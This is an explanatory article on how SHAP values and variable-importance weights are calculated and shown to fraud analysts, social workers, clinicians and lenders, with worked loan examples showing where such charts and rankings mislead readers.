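# SHAP values and variable-importance weights as explanations for non-specialist decision makers: what they show and where they mislead

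## Who is shown these numbers, and what are they for?

SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations) and variable-importance weights are numbers used to explain a predictive model's output. SHAP values divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. For example, they might attribute part of an applicant's risk score to income and part to missed payments. Variable-importance weights rank the inputs by how much the model relies on them over many cases. Data scientists use both to inspect their own models. People who have never built a model also see them, including fraud analysts, nurses, social workers and lenders.

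At one large online retailer, a model scores every card payment for fraud from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score under 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those that score 617 or more, about 3%. Fraud analysts review most of the rest. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the analyst's screen, which shows the score, the addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the history of the card. The version with explanations also shows six factors from the model, in red if they pulled the score towards fraud and in green if they pulled it away. The analyst takes about a minute to approve the payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. Because the automatic rules handle the easy payments, analysts see the coloured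 factors mostly on cases that the score alone does not settle.

The design has changed little since. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave analysts a screen with a risk score between 0 and 1, the score's percentile and a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. The screen also had short sentences next to the chart that the software derived from the same values, such as "Age value of 70 is high".

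### What goes into the model and what comes out

Models of this kind work on tables. Each row is a case (a payment, a patient, a child) and each column is a feature, an input variable as the model receives it. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and it then turns each new row into a number. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a hospital tool authorised by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, takes up to 22 inputs from a patient's electronic record and returns a risk score and one of four risk categories. Other models take far more. The retailer's fraud model had 111 features when Jesus, Bento and colleagues studied it in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), and a child-welfare model in a Colorado county had 461.

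A chart with 461 bars is too big for a screen, and many column names mean nothing outside the data team, so designers show only some of the features and describe them in plain language. Jesus and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions, replaced each column name with a plain description and converted seconds into days. Each item on such a display is a factor, which may combine several features.

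A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many cases. SHAP values are local to begin with, while variable-importance weights are global. Which kind a person needs depends on the decision. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need a local explanation of one forecast, and a government body setting water policy, which may need a global one.

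### Where the charts appear

Fraud review is one setting where people are shown these numbers, and child-welfare screening is another. Teams of social workers spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before they decide whether to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that shows them how each factor raised or lowered the child's risk score.

Hospitals show staff risk scores and the factors that contribute to them. Houston Methodist's tip sheet *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021) directs physicians to a report in the patient's chart that has both. *Early Warning Index* (Bertsimas et al., 2025) describes a newer deterioration score, already in use, whose contributions are SHAP values. In clinical research, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han et al., 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations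 with clinicians and other users, and over 80% of them concerned SHAP or other methods that developers apply to a finished model from outside.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, is about how lenders can explain AI's role in their decisions. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 81% of the firms that used AI used some method of explanation, 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP. The most common type of model, at 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Nobody can follow such a sum by eye, which accounts for much of the demand for explanations. The survey counted firms that use these methods, whether they show the results to loan officers or only to the modelling team.

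### The readers

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people around a model by how well they know the technique and the domain. Developers know the technique well but the domain poorly, while doctors and bankers who use the output know the domain but not the technique. Auditors have moderate knowledge of both, and the patients and customers the predictions are about often know little of either. "Non-specialist" here therefore refers only to a person's knowledge of the technique. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) defines non-expert users as people without training in machine learning who use a system's predictions to do their work, a definition that can include a senior surgeon. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery.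 They had an average of 17.5 years of practice and no machine-learning experience.

Decision makers first want to check the score. In Colorado, 19 screeners in three teams worked through real past referrals, seeing the 1-to-20 risk score but no explanation of it. One team told Zytek, Liu and colleagues that it wished it knew how the model had reached the score. In interviews, the screeners said it would help to know how important each factor had been.

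They also want a way to decide what to do when the model's score conflicts with their own judgment. The Colorado teams had none. Sometimes they ignored the score, and sometimes they tried to guess what lay behind it; one team went back to the family's history because the score was so high. A list of contributions could help. It might show a screener that the model doesn't use something the caller said on the phone, which would be a reason to discount the score. Or it might show four earlier referrals that the screener had overlooked, in which case the screener should revise their own view. The screener has to work out from the same chart which situation applies.

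Non-specialist decision makers want to act, usually fast. A fraud analyst has little use for a full account of the model, but benefits from knowing which two or three lines of the transaction to check.

People affected by a decision want to understand it and, if it went against them, to contest it or find out what they could do differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It is doubtful that a SHAP chart provides this. Experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, disagreed. Some found the SHAP plot somewhat useful, others found it uninformative or possibly misleading, and one thought plain text would suit an average consumer better. They did see partial value for contesting a decision, since the customer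 would at least know where to inquire further. One participant pointed out, however, that customers can contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

Developers want explanations that help them debug a model. Chromik retells a well-known case in which a model scored well at telling dogs from wolves in photographs, but an explanation method showed that it was sorting them by whether there was snow in the background. A developer who sees this can collect better pictures and retrain the model. A doctor or social worker who finds a similar flaw in a risk score cannot fix the model and still has to make a decision about the case.

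These charts may not suit decision makers. Dhar and colleagues match explanation methods to readers, and they assign SHAP to developers and auditors. For people who use a model's output or live with its consequences, they recommend counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output. By this matching, the chart on the fraud analyst's screen suits the colleague who built the model rather than the analyst. But Dhar and colleagues base the matching on each group's goals rather than on a test, and the Colorado screeners wanted to know the weight of each factor as well as the answers to what-if questions.

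### The three charts

A bar chart is a common way to show SHAP values for one case. Each factor has a bar whose length shows the size of its contribution and whose colour or direction shows the sign. Variable-importance weights are normally shown as bar charts too, so a reader has to check the caption to know whether the bars describe this case or the whole model.

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that each bar in a waterfall chart starts where the previous one ends, and that the first starts at the average prediction, which is the model's mean output over a reference group of cases. The last bar ends at the prediction for the individual case, because the SHAP values add up to exactly the difference between that prediction and the average. A flood-insurance example from *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) shows the arithmetic. The table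 lists the five largest contributions separately and combines the rest.

| Step | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.3175 |
| Basement, type 0 | −0.0407 | 0.2768 |
| Age of building | +0.0272 | 0.3040 |
| Damage cause, type 4 | +0.0227 | 0.3267 |
| Basement, type 3 | +0.0183 | 0.3450 |
| Damage cause, type 1 | +0.0174 | 0.3624 |
| Next five features | +0.0283 | 0.3907 |
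| All other features | +0.0089 | 0.3996 |

The model's output for this property is 0.3996, which is 0.0821 above average, and the contributions add up to that difference. The list would puzzle a homeowner because basement appears twice, once lowering the output and once raising it. This happens because the model has a separate yes-or-no column for each type of basement. It would also be puzzling that the published list stops after ten features and doesn't say which features contribute the remaining 0.0089, which is larger than three of the ten listed contributions.

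A force plot shows the same information in a single horizontal bar. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of how people read such displays, describes both charts as usually showing contributions that raise the output in red and those that lower it in blue. The waterfall shows them as separate arrows, with the smallest at the bottom and the largest at the top, while the force plot shows them as sections of the bar. Some clinical tools use force plots, including the web application in *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which gives a probability of sepsis and a force plot for each patient with bleeding in the brain.

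### Four questions that one bar can seem to answer

Suppose that the longest red bar on the fraud analyst's screen carries the label "time since last purchase with this card: 3 minutes". There are at least four things the analyst might take it to mean, each the answer to a different question:

1. What did the model use? The three minutes were among its inputs and pushed this score up.
2. What would change the output? Had the gap been three days, the score would have been lower, perhaps low enough for automatic approval.
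3. What causes the outcome in the world? Buying in quick succession leads to fraud.
4. Is the prediction right? This payment is fraudulent.

SHAP values come closest to answering the question of what the model used, because they only divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. A developer checking whether a model relies on snow in the background needs to know this. Any further conclusion is the reader's own inference, and the readers least involved with the model have the most reason to draw one.

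A customer with a high insurance quote, for example, wants to know what would change it. In the flood example, the largest upward contribution comes from the building's age, which the owner cannot change. *From Explaining to Enabling* points out that the SHAP calculation cannot leave out such features, so they are listed alongside the ones a person could act on.

Social workers care about causes because their job is to make children safer. The Colorado screeners asked for explanations of what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. Zytek, Liu and colleagues note that the model had not learned causal relationships, so no explanation of it could answer that question. When the researchers later showed the screeners a mock-up in which users could change a factor and see how the score changed, the screeners worried that people would read it as advice. In the fraud example, a short gap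 is a sign of theft because thieves tend to spend quickly on a stolen card. Making the buyer wait three days might lower the score, but it would not change whether the card was stolen.

Whether the prediction is right matters to every decision maker, but the SHAP bars alone don't show this. A program calculates SHAP values from the model, the case and a reference group, without using the actual outcome, so a wrong prediction gets as complete a chart as a correct one. Decision makers also need to know what a correct prediction would mean. The Colorado score estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, while the screeners have to decide whether to investigate a report that came in the day before. One team said that it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

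## How is a SHAP value calculated, and what exactly does it say?

A small loan example can show every step of the calculation. A lender's risk model starts each applicant at 10 points, with more points meaning more risk. It adds 20 points for a missed payment, 10 for high debt, and a further 20 if the applicant has both. The reference group is the lender's past applicants, of whom 25% had missed a payment and 50% had high debt. Those with high debt were as likely to have missed a payment as the rest, so 12.5% had both. The average prediction for the group is therefore 10 + (20 × 0.25) + (10 × 0.5) + (20 × 0.125) = 22.5 points.

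A new applicant with a missed payment and high debt scores 60, which is 37.5 points above average. A SHAP chart divides those 37.5 points between the two features. The scoring rule doesn't determine the split, because the further 20 points are an interaction (an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another) and belong to neither feature alone. Any chart with one bar per feature needs a rule for dividing them, and SHAP takes its rule from game theory.

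### From glove traders to predictions

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley derived from a few axioms what a cooperative game is worth to each player. His 1967 paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a version that is easier to calculate with. In this version, the players join the group one at a time, and a player's value is the average amount they add to what the group can earn, taken over every possible order of arrival.

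One of the examples is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove sell for $1 as a pair and odd gloves are worthless. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each. The three traders can arrive in six possible orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in the four orders where they don't arrive first, so their value is about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair in only one order and gets about 17 cents.

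Anyone who applies Shapley's rule to a risk model first has to decide what the model would predict with some of its columns missing, since most models cannot run that way. The glove example avoids this problem because it is clear what any group of traders could earn without the others.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the use of Shapley's rule for whole regression models back to 1987. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is true. Hiding either input leaves the answer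 certain, so the earlier methods give both inputs a contribution of zero, although nothing else produced the answer. Shapley's rule avoids this by also considering the case where both are hidden, in which the chance of a true result is 3/4. Revealing either input raises the chance to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing, so each input gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They pointed out that six existing explanation methods produce the same kind of result, a starting value plus one number per feature. They used older results from game theory to prove that only one explanation of this kind has three properties they considered desirable, and that its numbers are Shapley values.

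### The loan example worked through

The players are now the two features. A coalition is a set of features treated as known. Its worth is the model's expected score when those features keep the applicant's values and the others take values drawn from the past applicants.

| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 |
| Missed payment | 45 |
| High debt | 30 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 60 |

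The 45, for example, is the sum of 30 points that are already certain (10 to start with and 20 for the missed payment) and 15 points for possible high debt. High debt would add 30 points on top, and half of the past applicants had it, so half of those points are counted. Two features can become known in only two orders.

| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then debt | 22.5 | 15 |
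| Debt, then missed payment | 30 | 7.5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 26.25 | 11.25 |

The two SHAP values sum to 37.5, as they should.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate the same numbers another way, which shows how the features share the interaction. The missed payment alone raises the expected score by 22.5 points and the debt alone raises it by 7.5, for a total of 30. Together they raise it by 37.5. The extra 7.5 points are the interaction, measured from the average, and each feature gets half, or 3.75. The interaction is smaller than the 20 points in the scoring rule because the expected scores already allow for the chance that an applicant with one of the two features also has the other.

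The same procedure gives SHAP values for every other kind of applicant:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP value, payment record | SHAP value, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt | 60 | +26.25 | +11.25 |
| Missed payment only | 30 | +18.75 | −11.25 |
| High debt only | 20 | −8.75 | +6.25 |
| Neither | 10 | −6.25 | −6.25 |

A missed payment counts for 26.25 points in one applicant's chart and 18.75 in another's, though the model and the reference group are the same. Neither number appears in the scoring rule, which adds 20 points for a missed payment, or 40 if the applicant also has high debt. An applicant with no missed payments also gets a bar for that factor, showing a negative contribution, because a quarter of the reference group had missed a payment.

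### The formula

For any number of features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain *i*. The symbols mean the following:

- φᵢ (phi) is the SHAP value of feature *i* for this one case.
- d is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in the coalition S.
- v(S) is the worth of S, the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.
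- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the expected output when feature *i* joins S.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.

The fraction with the factorials is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. In the loan example both fractions are 1/2. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *i* joins first or last, and 1/6 when it joins second, after one particular feature.

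Almost all the difficulty is in v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation, which is the model's average output over cases that resemble the one being explained in the known features. Much SHAP software instead draws values for the absent features from the whole reference group, regardless of the known features. The two definitions agree in the loan example because its features are independent, but they can give different charts when features are related.

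### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley started with a set of requirements, or axioms, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The 1953 paper has three axioms, and later texts usually list four: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Kumar and colleagues point out that if symmetry, dummy or additivity is dropped, other ways of dividing the same total become possible. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust a SHAP chart only if each axiom is something a reader would want from an explanation.

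**Efficiency** is the property that makes a waterfall chart end exactly at the prediction. A reader can check this if the chart includes every feature or a bar for "all others". But the check is weak, because splitting the applicant's 37.5 points into 22.5 and 15, or into 30 and 7.5, would also pass.

**Symmetry** requires that two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition. A column's name and its position in the table therefore don't affect its value. Symmetry is also why the leftover 7.5 points are split equally. A loan officer might reasonably object that the missed payment deserves more of the blame, because debt may be harmless until someone starts missing payments. The axiom doesn't account for that kind of knowledge. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to relax the axiom by counting only the orders in which causes come before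 their effects. In the loan example, this would keep only one of the two orders, and the missed payment would get either 22.5 or 30 points instead of 26.25.

**Dummy** gives a value of zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. If the software draws values for absent features without regard to the known ones, a column that the model ignores cannot get a bar. However, a feature with no bar can still affect the score. For example, a different model might have two yes-or-no inputs, owning a car and renting a home, each true for half of the reference group and independent of the other. It gives 30 points for neither, 10 for renting only, 0 for a car only and 20 for both, so the average is 15. For an applicant with both, the car lowers the expected score from 15 to 10 if it becomes known first, and raises it from 15 to 20 if it becomes known after the renting. The two changes cancel,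 so the car has a SHAP value of zero, even though the same applicant without a car would score 10 instead of 20.

A feature can also get a bar without being needed for the result. Suppose the first lender declines everyone who has a missed payment or high debt, which is 62.5% of past applicants. An applicant with a missed payment and low debt is declined, and would be declined whatever their debt. Low debt still gets a SHAP value of −18.75 percentage points, because in the order where it comes first, it lowers the expected refusal rate from 62.5% to 25%.

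*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that both things can happen, even with exactly calculated values, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. It concludes that Shapley values should be expected to mislead decision makers, but this goes further than the proof, which concerns functions and not readers. A defender of SHAP can answer that low debt did count in the applicant's favour and was outweighed. A reader who takes a bar to mean "the decision needed this" could still be misled.

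**Additivity** applies to scores that are sums or averages of other scores. If a lender adds the outputs of two models, each feature's SHAP value for the total is the sum of its SHAP values for the two models, and averages work the same way. This matters mostly to programmers, who use it to handle models built from hundreds of trees. It doesn't describe how the features work inside the model, though readers can easily think it does. The bars for 26.25 and 11.25 add up even though the model contains a large interaction, which nobody could detect from the two bars.

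H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity and dummy can be replaced by the single condition that a player's value depends only on what that player adds to each coalition (described in Hart, 1990, *Advances in Value Theory*). Lundberg and Lee build on this result with a property they call consistency. If a lender changes its model so that a missed payment adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the SHAP value of the missed payment cannot fall. Without such a property, a new version of a model could rely more on a feature but show a shorter bar for it.

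Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one test, 52 people read a story about three men whose joint earnings depend on the best quiz score among them. The men answer five, four and zero questions correctly and earn $5 together. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. For this story and another about a sickness score, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is some evidence that the axioms fit ordinary ideas of sharing credit. But the participants knew the complete rule behind each total, and people looking at a fraud score don't.

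### Models without interactions

SHAP values are easiest to interpret for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Assume again that the software draws absent features from the reference group regardless of the known ones. Before feature *i* becomes known, its term in the expected output is its coefficient times its mean in the reference group. Afterwards the term is the coefficient times the applicant's own value. No other term changes, so the step has the same size in every order, and averaging over the orders makes no difference:

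φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its mean. If a model takes off half a point for every £1,000 of income, an applicant who earns £30,000 in a group that averages £40,000 gets −0.5 × (30 − 40) = +5 points. Lundberg and Lee state the same result, but they give the starting value, to which the SHAP values are added, as the model's intercept, b. In general the starting value is the average prediction, which equals b only when the inputs' averages contribute nothing in total, for example because every input has a mean of zero.

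Without its interaction, the lender's model would average 20 points and give the applicant 40. The missed payment would get a SHAP value of 20 × (1 − 0.25) = 15 points and the debt 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. The scoring rule adds 20 points for a missed payment relative to someone who never missed one, but the chart shows 15 because SHAP compares the applicant with a group in which a quarter missed a payment. Both figures are correct, though an applicant who has read the rule might suspect an error.

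### Shortcuts for real models

Each feature can be known or unknown, so d features form 2^d coalitions. Two features form four coalitions, and twenty form 1,048,576. Covert and Lee (2022), in the university lecture *Shapley values*, put the limit for exact calculation by the general formula at about twenty features. The retailer's fraud model has 111 features and therefore about 2.6 × 10³³ coalitions, and the worth of each one is an average over many reference cases.

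Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with this by sampling. Their program picks a random order of the features and a random comparison case. For every feature that comes before the missed payment in that order, it replaces the comparison case's value with the applicant's. It then runs the model twice, once with the applicant's payment record and once with the comparison case's. The average difference between the two scores, taken over many such draws, approaches the SHAP value.

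In the loan example, with past applicants as the comparison cases, the exact value for the missed payment is 26.25 points, but a single draw gives 0, 20 or 40. The average of 100 draws has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it would often be 25 or 28. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.17. For models that output a probability, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that about 65,000 draws per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to bring 99% of contributions within 0.01 of their true value. In their experiments, about 1,000 draws per feature already gave a reasonably small error. Explaining one prediction from a model with 279 features could still take more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

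KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and usually needs fewer runs of it for the same accuracy. It uses regression to find one number per feature, the SHAP value. For each coalition, the average prediction plus the numbers for its features should come as close as possible to the coalition's worth. With all the features included, the total must match the prediction exactly. In the loan example, the two numbers must sum to 37.5 and be as close as possible to 22.5 and 7.5, the amounts that each feature adds by itself. Those amounts fall 7.5 short of the total, so the best fit raises each by 3.75, which gives 26.25 and 11.25 again.

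With more features the regression needs particular weights to arrive at Shapley values. The weight of a coalition S is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. Out of ten features, a coalition with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition with five.

KernelSHAP saves time by using a sample of the coalitions instead of all of them, so its results are estimates that can change from one run to the next, and two bars of similar length in the chart may swap places. The program forces the values to sum to the right total, so checking the sum will not reveal that the sample was far too small.

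*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains TreeSHAP, which avoids sampling coalitions but works only for decision trees and sums of trees, such as the gradient-boosting models common in finance. A tree sends each case through a short series of questions to a leaf, which holds a number. If the feature in a question is unknown, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. The algorithm goes through the tree once, tracking what proportion of all coalitions reaches each leaf, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every coalition. Because of additivity, it can handle the trees one by one and add up the results.

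The number of steps in this version of TreeSHAP grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves on any tree and D is the greatest depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, that is 400,000 steps, regardless of how many columns the table has. The result is exact for this version's definition of an absent feature, but a later version uses a different definition.

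Even these methods are too slow for some systems. Fraud systems have to respond within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's SHAP values in a single pass. Its predictions were close to KernelSHAP results based on many samples.

### What to tell the applicant

The model adds either 20 or 40 points for a missed payment, and without the missed payment this applicant's score would fall by 40. It would therefore be inaccurate to tell the applicant that "your missed payment added 26.25 points". The missed payment accounts for 70% of the difference between the applicant's score and the average, not 70% of the score itself, and that average depends on other people's scores.

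Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions mean something only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that anyone who reports the numbers should report the assumptions too. Kumar and colleagues would restrict Shapley-based explanations to narrow settings in which they have a clear interpretation. The loan example is such a setting, with two independent features and a known reference group, and even here an accurate statement is a mouthful:

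> "Our risk model gave you 60 points, 37.5 more than the average for our past applicants. We attribute 26.25 of those extra points to your missed payment. That is how much learning about the missed payment raises the model's expected score, averaged over learning about it before your debt and after it."

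## What does a variable-importance weight say about a model, and about one case?

A lender that can explain one applicant's score may also want to tell its loan officers or the public what its model relies on in general. One way is to calculate the SHAP values of all past applicants, drop the minus signs and average them for each feature. In the loan example, this gives 11.25 points for the payment record and 7.5 points for debt, a total of 18.75. The lender could publish the result as "payment record 60%, debt 40%".

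Data scientists call these averages mean absolute SHAP values. They are one of several kinds of variable-importance weight, and the other kinds give different percentages for the same lender.

### Five kinds of weight

A linear model has a coefficient for each feature, but the coefficient's size depends on the feature's units. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction. Analysts therefore multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies between cases. The result, called a standardised coefficient, is how much the output changes when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

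Impurity importance exists only for decision trees and models built from them. The fitting software chooses each question in a tree so that the cases within each resulting group have outcomes as similar as possible. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are, and a feature's weight is the total reduction in impurity from all the questions about that feature. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual version is Gini importance.

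Permutation importance works for any model. The analyst shuffles one column, such as payment record, so that each applicant gets another applicant's value at random, then reruns the model without refitting it. The weight is the resulting rise in the model's error.

Drop-and-retrain importance is the rise in error when developers fit a new model without a given column of data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that this compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either relies on the column. A lender can still use it to decide whether the column is worth paying for.

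The table gives all five weights for the loan example. It assumes that the scores are right on average for every kind of applicant, and it measures errors in squared points. The coefficients come from a linear model of the same data, and the impurity importance comes from a single decision tree that splits on missed payments first.

| Weight | Payment record | Debt | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
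| Standardised coefficient | 13.0 | 7.5 | 63 and 37 |
| Impurity importance | 168.75 | 75 | 69 and 31 |
| Permutation importance | 375 | 150 | 71 and 29 |
| Drop-and-retrain importance | 187.5 | 75 | 71 and 29 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 11.25 | 7.5 | 60 and 40 |

Shuffling changes the payment record of 37.5% of applicants. A changed record moves the score by 20 points if debt is low and by 40 if it is high, and the average of the squares of these two changes is 1,000. Under the table's assumptions, the error therefore rises by 37.5% of 1,000, or 375. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which is why the payment record gets 71% here but 60% from SHAP values. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which calculation produced it.

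The weights also differ in what they measure. Standardised coefficients and mean absolute SHAP values measure how far the output moves. Permutation and drop-and-retrain importance measure how much accuracy the model loses. Impurity importance is closer to these accuracy measures, but it measures fit to the cases developers used to build the model.

Suppose that, because of an accident in its training data, the lender's model also adds 10 points to every application with an odd reference number. Each applicant then has a SHAP value of +5 or −5 for the reference number, which would appear in the published list at 21%. Its permutation importance on new applications would be about zero, because odd numbers predict nothing, so shuffling them doesn't increase the model's errors. A manager deciding which columns to keep needs the permutation importance, but an applicant refused because of an odd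 number would want to know about the 21%.

### From all applicants to one

The lender's 60% and 40% are averages over four kinds of applicant. For each kind, the next table shows each feature's share of the SHAP values, ignoring their signs, and whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Payment record | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt | 12.5% | 70%, raises | 30%, raises |
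| Missed payment only | 12.5% | 62.5%, raises | 37.5%, lowers |
| High debt only | 37.5% | 58%, lowers | 42%, raises |
| Neither | 37.5% | 50%, lowers | 50%, lowers |

None of the applicants has a 60 to 40 split. A loan officer who applied the published weights to the applicant with 60 points would attribute 36 of those points to the missed payment, but its SHAP value is 26.25, measured from the average of 22.5. The officer also couldn't learn from the weights that debt helps half of all applicants, because the calculation drops the signs. Unsurprisingly, the Colorado child-welfare screeners, who decide one case at a time, had little use for global importance.

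Millions of people see weights like these for the FICO score, a credit score used by 90% of the top US lenders. FICO (2026) gives approximate weights for five categories: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for credit mix and new credit. Because FICO describes each percentage as the part of a score that is "based on" the category, someone with a score of 700 might mistakenly conclude that 245 of their points come from paying on time.

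According to myFICO's consumer page *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, the percentages given for each factor in a FICO score are for the general population and may differ for other credit profiles. For example, FICO calculates scores differently for people who are new to credit than for people with a long credit history. According to the same page, nobody can measure the exact impact of one factor without looking at the person's entire credit report.

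Even FICO sometimes infers the effect on an individual from a category's general weight. In its guide, FICO says applying for new credit has a fairly modest effect because the category accounts for only about 10% of a score, though the effect can be greater for people with few accounts or a short history. FICO also provides a list of "score factors" with each score, starting with whatever affected that person's score the most. This list is a local explanation, and its order can differ from that of the percentages. For example, amounts owed may come first for a person who has never paid late.

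### Rare but decisive factors

Averages can almost completely hide a factor that matters enormously to a few people. Suppose the lender adds a fraud flag to its model. The flag is worth 80 points, more than the highest score anyone can get without it, and one applicant in 1,000 has it, regardless of their payments and debt. For that applicant, the flag's SHAP value is 80 × (1 − 0.001) = 79.92 points. For each of the other 999 it is −0.08. The mean absolute value is therefore

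(79.92 + 999 × 0.08) / 1,000 ≈ 0.16 points

which is less than 1% of the total. A loan officer who had studied the published weights would have no reason to expect the flag to settle a case.

The standard SHAP software ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value, which can miss rare features with a large influence. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), a study led from Microsoft Research, reports interviews with ten developers. All ten used such rankings somewhere in their work, including to explain models to other people, and some already knew about this weakness.

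The researchers compared the usual ranking with three others. The first ranks features by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The second uses the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of cases. The third uses the frequency in the top three, the share of cases in which a feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring signs.

One model used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth among its features by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were among the top three for 34%, although their mean absolute value was much lower (0.43).

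No single summary works for every purpose. In the loan example, the range would put the fraud flag first with 80 points, followed by the payment record with 35 and debt with 22.5. The flag would again not show up in the typical range, because 999 out of 1,000 applicants have the same value for it.

Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers the usual ranking, followed by all four together. The extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the usual ranking had made the developers overconfident. Five talked about using disagreements between the rankings as leads to investigate. One developer looked into a feature that ranked high by frequency and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped data. But the developers worried about the time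 needed to compare four charts.

The study had a small sample of seven people, all experienced users of such tools, who saw the rankings in the same order. A fraud analyst with a minute per payment would presumably have even less patience for four charts. The study is stronger evidence that one ranking can mislead than that showing four would help a decision maker.

### Features with many possible values

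Impurity importance, also called Gini importance, has its own bias, which can favour some features over others even when none is related to the outcome. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested it on random forests, models that combine many trees. They simulated 120 cases with an outcome that was effectively a coin toss and five features unrelated to it. One feature was a continuous number, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. All five should have received the same weight, but over 1,000 runs Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

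The cause is how the training algorithm chooses a tree's questions. There is only one way to sort two categories into two groups, but there are 524,287 ways to sort 20. One of those many ways is likely to fit the training cases by luck, and the feature gets credit for the fit. On a lender's chart, this could inflate the importance of a column such as the branch where someone applied.

Permutation importance did better in the same test, averaging close to zero for all five features. But it varied most between runs for the feature with 20 categories, so a chart from a single run could still seriously overstate or understate that feature's importance.

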